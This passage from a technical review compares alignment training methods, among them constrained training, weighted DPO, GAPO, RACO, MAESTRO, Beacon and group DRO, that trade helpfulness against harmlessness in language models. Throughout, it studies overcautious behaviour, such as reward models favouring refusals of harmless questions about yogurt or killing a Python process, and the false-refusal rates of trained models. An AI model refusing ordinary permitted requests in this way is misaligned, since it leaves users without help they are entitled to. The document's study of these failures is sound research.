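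Hounie and colleagues also report no refusal rate for safe prompts, although their method is designed to control refusals as well as harm. On unsafe prompts, a check for stock refusal phrases found a failure rate of 0.2%, and a separate classifier judged 3.4% of responses harmful on the second safety test. The safe training prompts were general instructions, so the experiment never applied the limit on refusals to benign-sensitive questions. The win rate would fall if the model started refusing ordinary requests, but it might not fall noticeably if the model refused only harmless questions that contain the word "kill".

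A developer could add benign-sensitive prompts to the safe set so that the maximum also covers the Python question. Even then, the maximum applies only to one standard refusal, and a model could still decline in different words.

Meeting the limits in training doesn't guarantee that a model meets them on new prompts. On a different safety dataset, Hounie and colleagues' method changed the probabilities the model gave to unsafe responses in the training data but hardly affected those in the held-out data. In a separate experiment on preference pairs, the method ordered 5% more of the training pairs correctly than a rival method, but the two ordered the same number of test pairs correctly.

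### Choosing the limits

Critics can object that any limit is arbitrary. A developer has no mathematical reason to allow 1% harmful compliance instead of 2%, and a limit of −0.4 on a learned cost score is even harder to justify. Defining harm involves the same sort of choice. Pandit and colleagues labelled an answer unsafe if its information could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. They therefore gave that label to an answer about how citizens in a dystopian novel might smuggle information past surveillance. A tight limit on harm measured this way would teach the model to refuse some novelists' requests.

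Supporters of constraints reply that other people can inspect and challenge a stated limit. Pandit and colleagues make this argument for their objective, saying that it makes its priorities explicit by treating harmlessness as non-negotiable. The argument is strongest when the limit uses a unit that outsiders can measure. A regulator could test a promise that a model will answer no more than 1% of harmful requests in any category and refuse no more than 2% of benign-sensitive ones. Publishing a cost limit of −0.4 would reveal much less unless the developer also published the cost model and its training labels.

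At the solution, the multiplier also measures how quickly the best achievable value of the objective falls as the developer tightens the limit. In the example of the two answers, it settled at about 1.48, so lowering the limit by 0.1 would reduce that value by about 0.15. The developer still has to decide whether that reduction is acceptable, but can see it before choosing.

Limits on both refusal errors can also conflict. A model that can't distinguish the Python question from the question about the neighbour can't reliably refuse one and answer the other, so the multipliers on both prompts would keep rising. The developer would have to loosen one limit or find training data that teach the model the difference.

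## The case for weighting helpfulness against harmlessness

If the loss is convex and training succeeds, constrained training and worst-group training each arrive at a model that some fixed set of weights would also have produced, which weakens the case for both methods. A developer could instead search for those weights directly, using ordinary preference training for each run, with no adversary or multiplier to keep stable. If the model refuses too many harmless questions, the developer lowers the weight on harmlessness and trains again.

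### Two datasets and one weight

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate sets of preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what those words meant. For the harmlessness set, workers wrote prompts likely to draw harmful replies from the model, then chose the more harmless of two answers (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). A model trained on both sets was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpfulness set alone.

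With two such datasets, the weighted version of the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\pi)=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{harmless}})+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{helpful}}),$$

where $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. A developer who simply pools the data has already chosen a weight, because $w$ is then the harmlessness set's share of the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the developer weights two reward scores in the same way: $w\,r_{\mathrm{harmless}}+(1-w)\,r_{\mathrm{helpful}}$.

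An invented example shows when one weight is enough. The question about killing a neighbour has the same scores as in the earlier example, but with the sign of the cost reversed.

| Question | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a neighbour | Usable advice | 5 | −4 |
| Killing a neighbour | Refusal | −1 | 1 |
| Killing a Python process | Explanation | 3 | 0 |
| Killing a Python process | Refusal | −1 | 1 |

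Refusing scores higher than answering once $w$ exceeds 0.55 for the question about the neighbour and 0.8 for the Python question. Any weight between those values rewards the right behaviour on both questions, so the developer needs nothing more elaborate than a single weight.

Now suppose the harmlessness scorer reacts to the word "kill" and gives the Python explanation −3 instead of 0. Refusing the Python question then scores higher than answering it whenever the weight is above 0.5. The model still needs a weight above 0.55 to refuse the question about the neighbour, so no single weight makes it answer the first question and refuse the second.

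Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a real fault of this kind in a harmlessness reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' data. The reward model gave high scores to refusals of questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and language models trained with a high weight on harmlessness learned to refuse them. A different harmlessness reward model penalized the same refusals. The way workers collected the data may explain the fault. If nearly every prompt in a harmlessness set is an attempt to provoke the language model, a reward model can do well on that set by always favouring refusals.

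Weighted sums can also miss some Pareto optimal models. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other available model is better on one objective without being worse on another. Suppose three models have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto optimal, but if the weights sum to 1, the balanced model always has a weighted score of 4, while one of the extreme models always has at least 5. This matters less if a developer can mix models, because sending half of all requests to each extreme model would average 5 on both scores, but few developers would want a product that behaved that way.

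### Adjusting the gradients

Some researchers keep the two objectives but replace the fixed weight with a rule based on the objectives' gradients. At each training step, one gradient gives the direction that improves helpfulness fastest, and the other does the same for harmlessness. Training on a weighted loss follows the weighted sum of the two. When the gradients conflict, following this sum can improve one objective and damage the other, even if another direction would improve both.

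Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, start from an older method called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It chooses the shortest possible weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\,\nabla J_i(\theta)\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

Here $J_i$ is the average reward for objective $i$. If the shortest average of the gradients is zero, no small step improves every objective. Otherwise, a small step along that average improves them all. However, MGDA improves the objectives at the same rate, which slows progress on an objective that still needs much improvement. GAPO, from Li and colleagues, first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, so that objectives with larger gradients improve faster.

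Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 4, the harmlessness gradient has length 1, and they are at right angles.

| Method | Improvement in helpfulness for each unit of improvement in harmlessness |
|---|---|
| MGDA | 1 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 4 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 16 |
| Fixed equal weights | 16 |

In this example, GAPO with $p=2$ moves in exactly the same direction as a fixed equal weighting. The methods differ when the gradients conflict.

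Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored its answers to held-out prompts. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
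| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO came closest to combining the strengths of the two single-objective models, although the scorer still classified about one in six of its responses as harmful. These scores came from the reward models used in training, so a model that had learned to exploit their faults would also score well. As a separate check, GPT-4o rated responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It also rated GAPO with $p=1$ above Safe RLHF, but rated $p=2$ much lower.

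Safe RLHF's weak result is probably due to its limit on harm. The starting model already met that limit on average, so the penalty on harm would have faded early in training, as Li and colleagues suspect. A stricter limit might have produced a safer model.

Comparing P-GAPO, a version of GAPO that accepts weights from the user, with an ordinary weighted reward is more useful for judging whether a plain weight is enough. P-GAPO did better in most cases when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), but slightly worse when they were lopsided (0.2 and 0.8).

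*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to DPO. Its method, RACO, needs no reward models and keeps the developer's weights as an anchor. Each step has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient of the DPO loss for each objective, and add the gradients using the developer's weights.
2. Find a correction, itself a mixture of the gradients, that helps whichever objective would otherwise improve least.
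3. Reduce any objective's coefficient in the correction that is larger than its weight.
4. Add the correction, scaled to a fraction $c$ of the weighted gradient's length, and update the model.

Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the correction's coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7. The third part cuts the harmlessness coefficient from 0.7 to 0.2, so harmlessness supplies 40% of the correction instead of 70%. Without this cut, the correction could override the developer's choice of weights.

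Their convergence theorem gives some support to the simpler approach. It shows that any point RACO converges to is also a critical point of the fixed weighted loss, where that loss has zero gradient. If the weighted loss had only one such point, RACO and plain weighted training would both converge to it. Language models' losses have many, so RACO may still reach a better one. The theorem's bound on convergence speed is also tightest when $c=0$, which is plain weighted training. At $c=0.8$, the value the researchers used for two of their models, the same guarantee requires 2.8 times as many steps.

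Chen, Li and colleagues compared RACO with plain weighted DPO and AMoPO, another DPO method for multiple objectives. They used BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, and had GPT-5.1 judge the answers, with priority given to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons against each method on all four models. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71%, and narrowly lost to both methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, in which case gaps of a few points mean little. The researchers also chose $c$ separately for different models, so developers have another parameter to tune.

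### An adversary that chooses the weights

Finding a weight by trial can take a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model separately for each of 11 weights on BeaverTails, which took about 102 GPU hours. Their own method, MAESTRO, took about 9 GPU hours. It trains a single model that reads the weights from its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", so a user can change the balance without retraining.

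Such a model needs practice with many different weights, and earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution. MAESTRO has an adversary choose the distribution $p$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w(\pi)\big],\qquad J_w(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[w\,r_{\mathrm{harmless}}+(1-w)\,r_{\mathrm{helpful}}\big].$$

The adversary shifts training towards the weights that currently give the model the lowest weighted reward. The set $\mathcal{P}$ keeps the weights spread out, so training doesn't change abruptly when a different weight becomes the worst.

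A lemma in the paper shows when training on an average can sacrifice a small, difficult region of weights. Suppose the difficult region makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. A robust model earns $u$ outside the region and $v$ inside it, where $v$ is no larger than $u$. A rival model earns $\Delta$ more outside and $\Delta$ less inside. The rival's average is then higher by

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\Delta,$$

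although its worst result is lower by $\Delta$. Average training therefore prefers the rival whenever the difficult region makes up less than half of the distribution. With $u=5$, $v=2$, $\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rival averages 5.5 and the robust model 4.7, while their worst results are 1 and 2.

Equal gains and losses keep the algebra simple, but the average favours a sacrifice whenever the loss inside the region is less than $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times the gain outside it. For a region with a 10% share, the loss can be up to nine times the gain. However, the lemma only shows which model average training would favour if both were available. A model that can respond differently to each weight may not have to sacrifice anything. Lee and colleagues also prove that a model that is close to optimal at every weight is close to optimal for the adversarial objective.

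The same arithmetic applies to a small group of prompts, but MAESTRO's adversary controls only how much helpfulness and harmlessness count. At each weight, $J_w$ is still an average over all prompts. If the model refuses benign-sensitive questions, the adversary can make training use $w=0.1$ more often, but it can't change how often the Python question appears. In worst-group training, the adversary reweights groups of prompts instead.

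In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With equal weights, it lists deer, turkey and other game and recommends checking local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. The three-group scheme would count this as a false refusal, but it may earn a high reward at the weight the user requested, in which case nothing would lead the adversary to correct it.

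On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's weighted reward at its worst weight was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best of four rival methods. In a summarization task where the objectives hardly conflicted, three of the four rivals scored higher than MAESTRO on this measure. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the adversary with three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF. For humour and helpfulness, all three did much worse than MAESTRO. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the pair that matters for refusals, the adversary's advantage was modest, and a fixed distribution concentrated near equal weights covered the same range of trade-offs.

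### Rewards set by prompt type

A single weight applies equally to the question about the neighbour and the Python question. A developer who can label training prompts as harmful or benign could instead reward different things on each. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with models that write out their reasoning before answering. GRPO here stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which each group is a set of sampled responses to the same prompt. It is a different method from Ramesh and colleagues' GRPO.

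Their method, Beacon, uses a reward model that scores each response for safety ($r_s$), usefulness ($r_u$) and honesty ($r_o$). If $\bar r$ is the mean of the three, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R=\begin{cases} r_s & \text{on a harmful prompt},\\ \min(r_s,\bar r) & \text{on a benign prompt}.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a refusal of the Python question scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while an explanation scores 0.9 on all three. A reward based on safety alone would favour the refusal, but Beacon's reward is 0.6 for the refusal and 0.9 for the explanation. The minimum also prevents usefulness from making up for poor safety. An answer that scores 0.2 for safety, 1.0 for usefulness and 0.9 for honesty has a mean of 0.7 but a reward of 0.2.

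Beacon includes two other changes that affect the balance. On benign prompts, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its behaviour before safety training. On harmful prompts, the model also learns from examples of safe responses. It needs these examples because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a model responds safely only 2% of the time, 85% of its sets of eight responses will contain no safe one. A reward that only marks responses safe or unsafe will then be the same for all eight, so GRPO can't learn from them.

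The table gives both error rates for two of the four models tested. HarmBench and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, and the XSTest column covers only the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.05% | 38.35% | 0.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct refusals | 24.42% | 28.05% | 37.60% |
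| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 27.74% | 30.10% | 2.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Beacon | 3.99% | 2.00% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.33% | 49.70% | 0.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Direct refusals | 32.39% | 32.60% | 50.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 18.77% | 12.40% | 25.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Beacon | 20.93% | 3.10% | 0.40% |

Beacon avoided nearly all the false refusals that other safety training caused, and it also removed most of Qwen3's harmful compliance. The DeepSeek model still gave harmful responses to a fifth of the HarmBench requests. Both models had refused only one of the 250 harmless prompts before any safety training, so there were almost no existing false refusals for Beacon to remove.

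An experiment on Qwen3-8B tested the KL penalty and the rewards that depend on prompt type, separately and together, with the method's other components in place. With neither, the model refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding only the rewards reduced this to 6.6%, adding only the penalty reduced it to 7.8%, and adding both reduced it to 1.2%, so the reward formula explains only part of the improvement.

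These results are the best evidence in this section that fixed rules can keep both errors low, but they don't show that worst-group training is unnecessary. Beacon needs labels for training prompts too, and it puts ordinary and benign-sensitive prompts in one benign category. If nearly all the prompts in that category were ordinary, the model could get most of the reward while refusing the benign-sensitive ones. The XSTest results suggest this didn't happen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare against a worst-group method.

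OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier refusal training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, penalizing content that violates the safety policy and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. A model can therefore earn reward for giving useful general information while leaving out the dangerous details.

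The two approaches differ most on borderline prompts. If a developer labels such a prompt harmful, Beacon's reward counts only safety, so a bare refusal can score as well as a reply that declines the risky part and helps with the rest. Safe-completion training would favour the more helpful reply, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of its scorer, just as Safe RLHF depends on its cost model.

### How large the trade-off is

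The choice of weight matters most if gains in harmlessness have a high cost in helpfulness. Two studies seem to disagree about this.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, using only the helpfulness data, only the harmlessness data, or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one. The table shows how often each kind preferred the correct response to XSTest prompts.

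| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The jointly trained models were 13 percentage points less accurate than the better specialist on harmful prompts and 27 points less accurate on harmless ones. But the specialists did well mainly because each nearly always preferred the same kind of response. When the two prompt types are weighted equally, both specialists average just over 50%, about the same as guessing, while the jointly trained models average 75%. Joint training taught the models much of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that neither specialist had learned. They still preferred the wrong response to more than a third of the harmless questions, which would make them poor guides for training a language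 model.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Switching off these shared neurons in the jointly trained models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, far more than switching off the neurons specific to one objective. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the jointly trained models. On harmlessness tasks, the two specialists' activity tended to push the results in opposite directions. This pattern hardly appeared on helpfulness tasks, so the evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons is mostly limited to harmlessness.

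Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found a milder conflict. They avoided joint training by using DPO to produce four separate models: one helpful, one unhelpful, one harmless and one harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and the same subtraction gives one for harmlessness. The final model is

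$$\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{base}}+\eta_{\mathrm{helpful}}\,\phi_{\mathrm{helpful}}+\eta_{\mathrm{harmless}}\,\phi_{\mathrm{harmless}},$$

where $\phi$ is a preference vector and $\eta$ is its weight. A developer can change the weights in seconds without retraining. Raising one weight improved the corresponding score at relatively little cost to the other.

Results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still show a trade-off between methods. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness. The refusal rate covers harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA. Reward Soup merges two models trained with reinforcement learning, while BFPO and "safe-first" DPO each train on a single ranking that combines helpfulness and harmlessness.

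| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| Safe-first DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |

Preference vectors had the highest helpfulness score and about half the refusal rate of the two most harmless methods. The methods with even fewer refusals were considerably less harmless. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts remain. When they added vectors for honesty and psychological support to a smaller model, helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67, although both scores stayed well above the starting model's.

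The two studies measured different things, so their findings can both be correct. Tanwar and Atanasova studied reward models that had to learn both objectives at once, while Liang and colleagues trained larger language models separately for each objective and combined them afterwards. Liang and colleagues also used different data. Their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has both helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pair of answers, whereas in HH-RLHF the two kinds of label belong to separate sets of prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova also compared their jointly trained models with specialists, which are a much harder standard than the untuned starting model.

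Reward models can also make the conflict look larger than it is. Lee and colleagues checked how often their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models ranked two responses to the same prompt in the same order. The two rankings matched only 26% of the time on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, while rankings from unrelated models would match about half the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable on prompts that ask for something dangerous, but the same harmlessness model also rewarded refusals of the yogurt question, where a good answer is both helpful and harmless.

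Helpfulness and harmlessness scores can also miss false refusals. When Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and its harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93, but its refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 10% to 70%. The gains reported for GAPO, RACO and MAESTRO were measured with similar scores or overall win rates, so they don't show that any of the three reduces false refusals.

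## Whether the objectives lead to different models

Group weights control how much each kind of prompt affects training, but they don't change how the answers are ranked. In the worked example, GR-DPO raised the benign-sensitive group's weight from 0.05 to 0.48. This gave the pair of answers to the Python question more influence on the model's parameters, while the explanation remained the preferred answer and the refusal the rejected one.

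Changing the weight $w$ on harmlessness relative to helpfulness can change which answer is best. In the earlier invented example, the Python explanation scored 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while the refusal scored −1 and 1. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a 50% chance and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal model then gives the explanation 82% of the time at $w=0.5$, but only 38% of the time at $w=0.9$. The multiplier in Safe RLHF has the same kind of effect.

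In weighted DPO, the effect of $w$ depends on whether the helpfulness and harmlessness labels cover the same pairs of answers. If they rank the same two answers in opposite orders, the loss on that pair is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the more harmless answer is $w$. If the two datasets contain different prompts, as in HH-RLHF, no pair has conflicting labels, and $w$ only sets how much each dataset counts in the loss, as a group weight would.

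### What an unrestricted model would learn

Ramesh and colleagues prove, in the lemma behind their choice of where to put the maximum, that an ideal model for ordinary training is also ideal for the robust version. The lemma concerns the stage that maximizes reward with a KL penalty. For a fixed reward, let $J_g(\pi)$ be the value of that objective on group $g$, and let $\pi^*$ be the solution from the DPO derivation. Substituting that solution into the objective gives

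$$J_g(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\big[\log Z(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second subtracts a penalty that is never negative, so the first term is an upper bound on the group's value. The penalty is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ reaches the bound in every group, and no other model can do better for the worst-off group.

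The expected DPO loss on a pair is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=q$, where $q$ is the share of labellers who prefer the winner. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a model with no limits on what it can represent could reach that value on every prompt separately. It would then minimize every group's loss, and so both the average and the maximum across groups.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that no policy beats $\pi^*$, which they call *the* optimal policy, but other policies can tie with it because the worst-group loss depends only on the group with the highest loss. Suppose 80% of labellers agree on each benign-sensitive pair and 95% agree on each harmful pair. The lowest possible losses are then 0.50 on the benign-sensitive group and 0.20 on the harmful group. Any model that reaches 0.50 on the benign-sensitive group has a worst-group loss of 0.50, as long as its loss on the harmful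 group is no higher than that. Such a model's implied preference for refusing harmful requests could be only 0.62, instead of 0.95. The mixed objective with $\chi$ below 1 removes these ties because it also includes the average loss.

With unlimited capacity and data, a worst-group loss has no advantage over ordinary DPO and determines less of the model's behaviour. A limit on harm or a different weight on helpfulness would still change the ideal model. Group weights can help only because real models may be too simple to fit every group, training data are finite, and developers penalize large parameters or stop training early.

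### A model that only sees a keyword

In the simplest case of limited capacity, the model's refusal margin depends only on whether the prompt contains the word "kill", so it is the same for the question about killing a neighbour and the Python question. Let $p = \sigma(\beta h)$ be the implied preference for refusing, where $h$ is computed with the refusal as the winner. The loss is then $-\log p$ on a harmful pair and $-\log(1-p)$ on a benign-sensitive pair.

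Suppose 90% of the training pairs that contain the word are harmful. Average training minimizes

$$-0.9\log p-0.1\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.9$. Worst-group training minimizes the larger of the two losses, which is lowest where they are equal, at $p=0.5$. A developer who requires a preference of at least 0.95 for refusing harmful requests gets 0.95 on the harmless ones too.

| Objective | Preference for refusing, both groups | Loss, harmful | Loss, benign-sensitive |
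|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Floor of 0.95 on harmful prompts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Each objective leads to a different balance between the two errors, but none reduces both. The worst-group solution has a margin of zero, the same as at the start of training. On these prompts, the robust method does best by undoing whatever the model learned about the word from preference training.

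The model needs a feature that reflects the user's purpose to separate the groups. Let $z$ be 1 for a harmful purpose and −1 for a harmless one, and let the scaled refusal margin be $a+bz$. The keyword model has $b=0$. If the model can use $z$, increasing $b$ raises the margin on harmful prompts and lowers it on harmless ones, so the model can meet every objective in the table without doing worse on either group.

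The model still learns to use $z$ at different speeds under the two objectives. At the average-loss solution, the gradient with respect to $b$ has size $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. At the worst-group solution, where the two groups have equal weight, it is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$. The model therefore starts learning the distinction 2.8 times as fast under worst-group training, because the many harmful pairs that the keyword already handles no longer dominate the update. Fixed equal weights would give the same speed.

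### Large networks that fit everything

Unlike the keyword model, neural networks usually have enough parameters to fit every training example, and they can fit the exceptions to a shortcut by memorizing them. Group DRO then has little left to correct, as in the hair-colour task under standard settings. With those settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in even the worst group on all three of their tasks.

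They then repeated the comparison with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and separately with training stopped after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test examples.

| Task | Standard settings: ordinary | Standard settings: group DRO | Strong penalty: ordinary | Strong penalty: group DRO | Early stopping: ordinary | Early stopping: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
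| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | – | – | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the image tasks, a stronger penalty and early stopping each made ordinary training worse for the rare group and group DRO much better. A restricted model can't fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. With early stopping, the ordinary bird model got 7.1% of its worst group's training examples right, while the group DRO model got 74.2%. The penalty needed on the image tasks was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. On the sentence pairs, the only task with a language model (BERT), a stronger penalty didn't help, and the whole gain came from stopping early.

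Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. In the bird model with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C=2$, the correction would add 0.28 to the loss of a group of 50 pairs and 0.07 to the loss of a group of 900. It raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% for birds and from 86.7% to 87.8% for hair colour.

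*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights on training examples can have no effect on the final model. ("ERM", empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) The paper considers any method that keeps changing these weights during training, including group DRO. In a linear model with a squared loss, each update adds multiples of the examples' feature vectors to the parameters. If the model has more parameters than examples and the examples are linearly independent, such updates can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly. Training that fits every example therefore ends at those parameters whatever the weights are, though the weights affect how fast it gets there.

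Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, training with inverse-size weights, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also extend the result to classification and to very wide neural networks, where the models' predictions become almost the same. Regularization changes the conclusion only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

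The squared-loss result applies closely to GR-IPO, which for log-linear models is a weighted regression towards a target margin. With more features than preference pairs, the model could usually give every pair exactly the target margin, and the group weights would then not affect the final solution. In Ramesh and colleagues' artificial experiments, the model had only four parameters to fit 300 pairs. It couldn't match both groups' reward functions, so the weights had to affect the solution. Those experiments show that adaptive weights help a model that is too simple for its data, but a language model with billions of parameters may not be too simple for its data.

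GR-DPO could still be useful despite this result, because developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, which is a form of early stopping. But its benefit may depend on when training stops. If a model trained long enough to bring the loss on all 50 benign-sensitive pairs close to zero, the group's weight would stop rising, even if the model still refused harmless questions it hadn't seen.

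When losses are non-convex, group DRO can favour a compromise that no fixed weighting would. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0. The example is artificial, so it doesn't establish how often neural networks behave this way.

### Equal group sizes as a rival

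If the gains come mostly from giving more weight to rare groups, a developer may not need an adversary. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two simpler methods. One samples from each group equally often, and the other deletes examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and added a fourth task, detecting toxic comments, where mentions of a religion or another identity are a misleading cue. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

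| Method | Hair colour | Waterbirds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Deletion | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On three of the four tasks, the last three methods differed by no more than the variation between runs. Ordinary training also did far better than in the original experiments (where it reached 47.8% on hair colour), perhaps because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned more of its settings. Group DRO's reputation may therefore come partly from weak baselines.

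The sentence pairs are the exception, and they resemble refusal data more than the other tasks do. Only about 7% of the training examples contained one of the negation words, so the shortcut helped with a small part of the data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing was too drastic a remedy for a mild problem. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest would leave about 9,100 of 206,000 examples, while group DRO could adjust the weights without discarding so much. In the dataset of 900 ordinary, 50 benign-sensitive and 50 harmful pairs, only about a tenth of the prompts would contain alarming words, and the same kind of deletion would leave 150 pairs. If the analogy holds, adaptive weights have a better chance of beating simple balancing on refusals than on the image tasks.

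Deleting examples was the method least sensitive to training settings. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for deletion, 12 for equal sampling and 10.3 for group DRO. This fits the theory, since deleting an example changes which solutions fit the data, while giving it a small positive weight does not, a distinction *Contextures* (2025) also makes. Training with deletion was also about seven times faster than with group DRO.

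All these methods needed group labels to choose their settings. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 14.9 points and deletion lost 10.4. A developer who uses GR-DPO but picks the final model by its average loss could lose much of the benefit.

Later work complicates the case for balancing. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced labels instead of groups, which doesn't require knowing the groups. On the hair-colour and toxic-comment tasks, sampling rare labels more often helped at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs. They think repeating examples from small groups made the models overfit those groups. Deleting examples to balance the labels avoided the collapse but lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird task, because it removed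 most of a small group that shared its label with a large one.

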